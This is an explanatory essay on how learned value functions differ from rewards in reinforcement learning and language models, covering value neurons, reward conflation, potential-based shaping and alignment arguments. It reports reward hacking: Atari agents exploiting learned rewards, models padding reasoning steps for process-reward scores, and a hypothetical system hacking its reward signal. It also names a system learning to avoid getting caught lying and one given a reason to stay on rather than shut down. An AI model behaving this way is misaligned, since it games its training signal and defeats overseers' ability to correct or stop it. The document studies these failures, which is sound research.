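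Rafailov and colleagues go further and conclude that any language model is soft-optimal for some reward function. That would include a model with random weights, so the result does not show that training has stored useful estimates of future reward. Similarly, a critic has an implied reward whatever numbers it contains. The reward function is also not unique, because adding the same amount to every logit in a state changes the Q-values and rewards but not the model's behaviour.

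Their empirical evidence is modest. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the position to management. The log-ratios from a DPO-trained model singled out the altered tokens, although the model had been trained only on people's judgements of whole summaries. They showed this on a handful of examples. In a larger test with 256 prompts, they searched for responses with a high overall probability, keeping the five best candidates at each step. This raised the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, but keeping more candidates produced very long summaries and worse results.

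### Value signals inside language models

The soft-optimal formula concerns a model's output probabilities, but other researchers have looked for values in the network's inner layers. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from one layer's activity whether a model would answer correctly. They trained it by TD, moving its estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next. When they kept only the inputs with the largest weights in the probe, less than 1 per cent of the layer's neurons predicted success about as well as the whole layer. They called these "value neurons".

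They tested the importance of these neurons in a maths-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5 by setting 1 per cent of the neurons in one layer to zero. The table below shows the effect on accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from an original accuracy of 75.2 per cent. The last column is for neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding the parts of a network that matter most.

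| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

A drop this large shows that the neurons matter for solving maths problems, but possibly for reasons unrelated to value. In layer 2, removing them also lowered accuracy on two other reasoning tests, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward, but it could also arise because reasoning answers are usually longer than factual ones, which gives small errors more chances to build up. They describe the interventions as "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". They have not ruled out that a probe trained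 on different responses would select different neurons, or that the selected neurons just have unusually large activity.

The values are also rough. Before the model started answering, the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Ranking by question length alone was right 62 per cent of the time, and for one model it did better than the probe. After the model had finished its answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80 per cent.

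Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created these neurons. The tested model was trained from the base version of Qwen-2.5 with rewards that a program could check, such as whether a final answer was right. When Xu and colleagues trained probes on the base model, its top 1 per cent of neurons shared roughly 44 per cent of their members with the top 1 per cent in the trained model, compared with about 1 per cent for random sets. A second model, trained from the same base by a different process, gave a similar result. The base model already contained information about its chances of success, so a critic need not have put it there.

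Xu and colleagues also found neurons that tracked TD errors, which they calculated by sampling continuations after each paragraph. The average correlation across layers was just 0.28, even though they used only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Still, when the model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph and a probe from the best layer chose between them, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for a random choice.

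A model can also estimate values from rewards described in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2024). In one task, Llama chose left or right to enter an "apple" or "orange" state, with no reward, and then chose again for a reward. Its choices fitted a Q-learning model better than one that considered only immediate rewards, so Llama was taking later rewards into account at the first choice.

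Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. Switching it off made the model perform worse and behave less like a Q-learner. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same block that correlated least with the TD error, and the model's behaviour stayed just as close to a Q-learner's. These switching-off results are stronger evidence than the correlation, which was the highest among many features.

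Llama was also given a sequence of states from a random walk, with no rewards. Some features then resembled the successor matrix and its TD errors. Llama's TD-like signals may therefore be part of a general ability to predict what comes next, as in the generalised-error theory of dopamine. In these tasks, the prompt lists every reward, so the sources of the values are still available, but there is no such list for a preference that training has built into the weights.

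Reinforcement learning may also attach new preferences to a general sense of good and bad that a model already has. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models on a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. One emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The researchers then measured how the models' internal activity differed between moves that led to the rewarded emoji and moves that led to the penalized one.

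On tasks unrelated to the maze, adding the resulting pattern of activity to a model changed its expressed mood, its confidence and how often it refused requests. According to *How's it going?*, a summary by one of the researchers, this worked even in models that had never seen the maze, and swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave the same results. The pattern also tended to distinguish right from wrong answers to maths questions. Han and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, but do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such evidence, treats it as a possible functional version of pleasant and unpleasant feeling. If a rewarded emoji and a correct sum both activate the pattern, the pattern alone does not show which one the model encountered.

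### Values in the choice of possibilities

An agent's values also depend on how it divides the world into states. If an agent cannot distinguish room A, which leads to food, from room D, which leads to water, it stores one value for both and cannot learn to prefer A to D. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that such divisions are part of what a person values.

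Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer attaches any reward to keeping meat and dairy apart, but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?". Asking "spicy or not?" might lead to a different meal. Masha's old values therefore still affect some choices by shaping which options come to mind.

The opposing view is that a division of possibilities only reflects values stored elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. If a designer wants a robot to escape from hedge mazes quickly, the goal, the mazes and the amount of computation required determine which details the robot should represent. This robot can use a flat map, whereas one that trims the hedges needs to represent their height.

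People's divisions also come from other sources, including language, culture and past experience. In one study that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. The French speakers were more likely to press when a moving object changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Keeping every division in line with current goals would take a lot of computation, so it makes sense that old ones persist. Aronowitz knows of no study testing whether past values persist in this way, so Masha's case remains a plausible extrapolation.

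The argument also affects what an inconsistent person should do. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who cares about birds but chooses windows by the number of panes and ignores the visible coatings that would protect birds better. On the usual view, Hamza has the right values and should change how he divides the options. Aronowitz instead calls him ambivalent, and thinks he could become consistent by changing either the division or his stated concern for birds. Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who picks up his brother's habit of noticing what matters to birds. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about them, but is unsure whether readers will agree.

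It is easier to accept that these divisions influence choices than that they count as values. An inaccurate map can change a traveller's route without being something the traveller wants. The division is more plausibly a value for Masha, whose question came from something Masha once cared about, than for Hamza, who may have overlooked the coatings.

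## When a stored value is treated as a reward

A value is a forecast, so it should fall once the agent has collected the expected reward or can no longer reach it. A reward can arrive again on every visit to a state, so if someone uses values as rewards, the agent can end up never leaving a state that was only a step toward the goal.

Suppose the agent in the three-room corridor can also wait in room C, which has a value of 1. With γ at 0.9, waiting for one step and then leaving is worth 0.9, so an agent that follows its values leaves at once. Suppose instead that the stored values replace the rewards, so that every step that starts in C earns 1. Leaving earns 1 and ends the episode, but waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent never takes the exit.

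A much smaller extra reward has the same effect. If the exit still gives 1 and every step in C gives an extra 0.12, leaving at once is worth 1.12 and waiting forever is worth 1.2.

### Three states and a slightly wrong reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even slight confusion between value and reward can ruin an agent's behaviour. A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is only a means to it. In the paper's example, a common state has a reward of 0, an instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and a terminal goal has a large reward, M.

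The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability ε, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state. The aim is to maximize average reward per step, without discounting.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

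Suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 5. Under this proxy, the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst under the true reward. Any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have the same effect, because the agent can spend all its time there but only about 1 per cent of its time at the terminal goal.

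Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here r is the true reward and V* is the value under the best policy. The positive constant c and the constant k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't change which policy is best. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1.

Because there is no discounting, V* measures how far future rewards exceed the long-run average. With the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The instrumental goal is worth nearly as much as the terminal goal, although its own reward is negative. The proxy with a 5 in the middle has a β of about 0.06, and a β just above 0.02 is enough to make the agent stay there.

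By their first theorem, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². When β is 0.06, M must therefore be above 2,500 for the proof to apply, but the failure already occurs at M = 100.

### How reward learning confuses the two

Designers sometimes create this problem through the rewards they choose. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap.

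Programs can also learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. If a robot is supposed to reach a treasure, people will prefer a clip of it moving towards the treasure to one of it moving away, even if it reaches the treasure in neither.

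Marklund and Van Roy proposed a more realistic model of such choices in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In this model, people score a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, as in an undiscounted n-step return.

Suppose one clip shows a step into a room worth 0.9 and another shows a step from the same place into a room worth 0. Neither step earns a reward. A person who follows this model chooses the first clip with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 71 per cent. The standard method has no term for what happens after the clip, so it can explain this preference only by giving the first room a reward 0.9 higher than the second.

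The second theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* generalises this example. It assumes unlimited data and comparisons between single steps from the same state, with enough comparisons to link all the states. The learned reward then equals the person's value function plus a constant, so β is 1. The third theorem shows that an agent trained on such a reward in the three-state example earns −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.01, this threshold is only about 1.01. If the comparisons are between longer clips instead of single steps, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

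Unlimited data is a strong assumption. With a value difference of 97, the person would almost never choose the common state over the instrumental goal, so a realistic number of choices would show which state the person prefers, but not by how much. The failure still occurs if the learned reward at the instrumental goal is more than about a hundredth of the learned reward at the terminal goal, both measured relative to the common state.

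Some misreadings of people's choices do less damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) assumes that people judge a clip by regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The standard method then learns each action's advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. If this advantage is used as the reward in the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal earns −1.97 per step and the intended cycle earns 0. Using the exact advantage function therefore preserves the best policy, but Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated it.

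A program could instead fit both a reward function and a value function to people's choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that this can reveal people's goals whatever they believe about the future, provided they choose as its model describes. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult in practice, and the three-state example shows that even a small remaining error can matter.

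### Evidence from Atari games

As evidence beyond their own example, Marklund and colleagues cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but an agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent paced below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues suggest that these agents received learned rewards for being in places from which they could expect to score.

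Ibarz and colleagues saw these failures when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Human foresight was probably not the cause, because the labels behind the frozen models appear to have come from a program that compared the game scores of 1.7-second clips, which involves no foresight. They blame imprecise timing. A comparison shows which clip earned more points but not when, so a reward model could end up rewarding the moments just before a score.

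Their experiments with human labels are better evidence that people reward means as well as ends. The annotators were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits" where agents repeated fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths that the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. Labelling mistakes contributed to the poor results in that game. In Beamrider, human labels worked better than the program's, probably because the annotators' hints happened to help.

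Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common. This remedy depends on the annotators recognising the exploit, which is easier in an Atari game than in many other tasks.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They still expect trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit states with high rewards but can often visit states with high value and low reward. In one hypothetical case, an AI therapist learns that it is good for a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave, so the therapist keeps producing short periods of resistance and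 never builds up to a cure. In another, people want a system to shut down, and the system learns a reward for steps towards shutdown, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

### Payments that cancel

Extra rewards for progress can speed up learning, and there is a safe way to provide them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with any function Φ (the potential) that gives each state a number. On a step from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

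γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses reward when it leaves. Over T steps, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks towards 0, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The values of all actions available in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and the best action stays the same.

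A loop between two rooms illustrates this. Suppose room X has a potential of 10, room Y has a potential of 4, and γ is 0.9. The step from X to Y gives a reward of 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4, and the step back gives 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. One round trip from X has a discounted return of −6.4 + 0.9 × 5 = −1.9, and endless round trips have a return of −1.9/(1 − 0.81) = −10. Staying in X gives a reward of −1 on every step, which also adds up to −10 after discounting. A plain bonus of 10 for each arrival in X would instead reward the agent for moving between the rooms forever.

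If an episode can end, the final state needs a potential of 0, or some of the added reward will remain. Ng and colleagues also show that an added reward that is not a difference in potential may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several famous failures of hand-made rewards to added rewards of this kind.

The table shows four reward schemes applied to the three-state example. The last scheme uses V* as the potential and sets γ to 1 because the example has no discounting.

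| What the agent receives | Staying at the instrumental goal, per step | Intended cycle, per step |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.97 |
| Proxy with 5 at the instrumental goal | 5 | 1.03 |
| Value in place of reward | 97.06 | 1.92 |
| True reward plus differences in value | −1 | 0.97 |

The TD error is the reward plus the difference in value between successive states. When the values are exact, its average is the action's advantage. This is why an exact advantage function, unlike a value function, can serve as a reward.

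Developers of language models have met a similar problem with process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. A score for a promising step resembles a value, and a language model that receives it as a reward can increase its total reward by writing more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models repeated unnecessary steps for this reason. One of its remedies uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, so extra steps can't raise the total without limit. This resembles potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy, but a limit on the total is a weaker guarantee.

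In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem, because those steps had much higher scores and the training method added the scores up. The paper proposes using the minimum score instead of the sum. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists repetition and reasoning without solving the problem among common ways that models exploit their rewards.

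### What alignment writers infer from learned values

AI alignment is the attempt to build systems that pursue what their designers intend. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), Steve Byrnes, who writes about possible future AI systems that learn as brains do, divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means the reward function matches the designer's intentions, and inner alignment means the value function rates plans in line with the reward they would eventually bring.

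Byrnes gives several reasons why values and rewards may diverge. Different value functions can fit the same history of rewards, so a system penalized every time it was caught lying may have learned to avoid lying or only to avoid getting caught. A system may also credit the wrong cause, like a person who is punched by one twin and becomes afraid of the other. And a system that invents new plans has to rate ideas unlike anything it has experienced, and its value function is least reliable for those ideas.

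A perfectly accurate value function would not solve the problem, because it would give a very high rating to a plan to hack the reward signal and set it to its maximum. A value function that rated this plan poorly would be misaligned by Byrnes's own definition. Byrnes concludes that a change to the value function is good if it brings the ratings closer to the designer's intentions, even if it makes them worse at predicting reward.

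As learning continues, TD updates should correct many of the errors that make divergence a concern, but only for plans that the system tries and can recover from if they fail. The updates would not correct the value of the hacking plan, because that plan would bring the predicted reward.

Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* is more hopeful. Herd argues that human preferences largely come from a critic that can value even abstract ideas such as freedom. If an AI system had a similar critic, developers could prompt it to think about human flourishing and then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. The critic's ratings would guide the system's planning and gradually train its habits. Herd adds that developers would still have to decide what to value, identify the right concepts and stop the values from drifting.

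One commenter objects that not all preferences are stored in the critic. A person's reward circuits would respond strongly to heroin, yet most people don't want to take it, and the commenter argues that this learned avoidance is stored in the actor. Herd replies that when people think ahead, the critic also rates the withdrawal and ruin that would follow. This is a fair answer for deliberate choices, but editing the critic alone may not remove a preference already stored in the actor.

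Another commenter doubts that such a critic would be stable, since a system that could reward itself just by thinking about freedom would have little reason to act. Herd expects the critic to learn the difference between imagining an outcome and achieving it, because real rewards and punishments would influence it more strongly than imagined ones.

TD learning raises a further difficulty for Herd's proposal, because later updates will tend to remove the value that developers have added if no reward supports it. If they freeze the critic, the value won't fall when the system has done what they wanted, so the system may try to stay wherever the concept is active. If they add a reward for the concept, they risk the failure in the three-state example. The edit is safest when the concept reliably leads to outcomes the system is already rewarded for, but then ordinary learning might have produced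 the value anyway.

Some writers distinguish two meanings of "goal". A target state is a condition an agent acts to bring about, such as eating an ice cream. A success metric is the quantity an agent uses to learn which states are worth pursuing, such as a reward signal. Instrumental and terminal goals are both target states. In the three-state example, the instrumental goal should only be a target state on the way to the terminal goal, but conflation also makes it part of the success metric.

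The distinction is less clear for an agent that has finished learning. A language model trained without a critic has preferences in its weights but need not contain any measure of success, so that measure may belong only to the training process. Defenders of the distinction answer that an agent that keeps learning needs a common scale to weigh a familiar reward against the chance of finding a better one. The argument is a good one when applied to animals and other continual learners, but even they could compare the two using learned values, without aiming at the reward signal.
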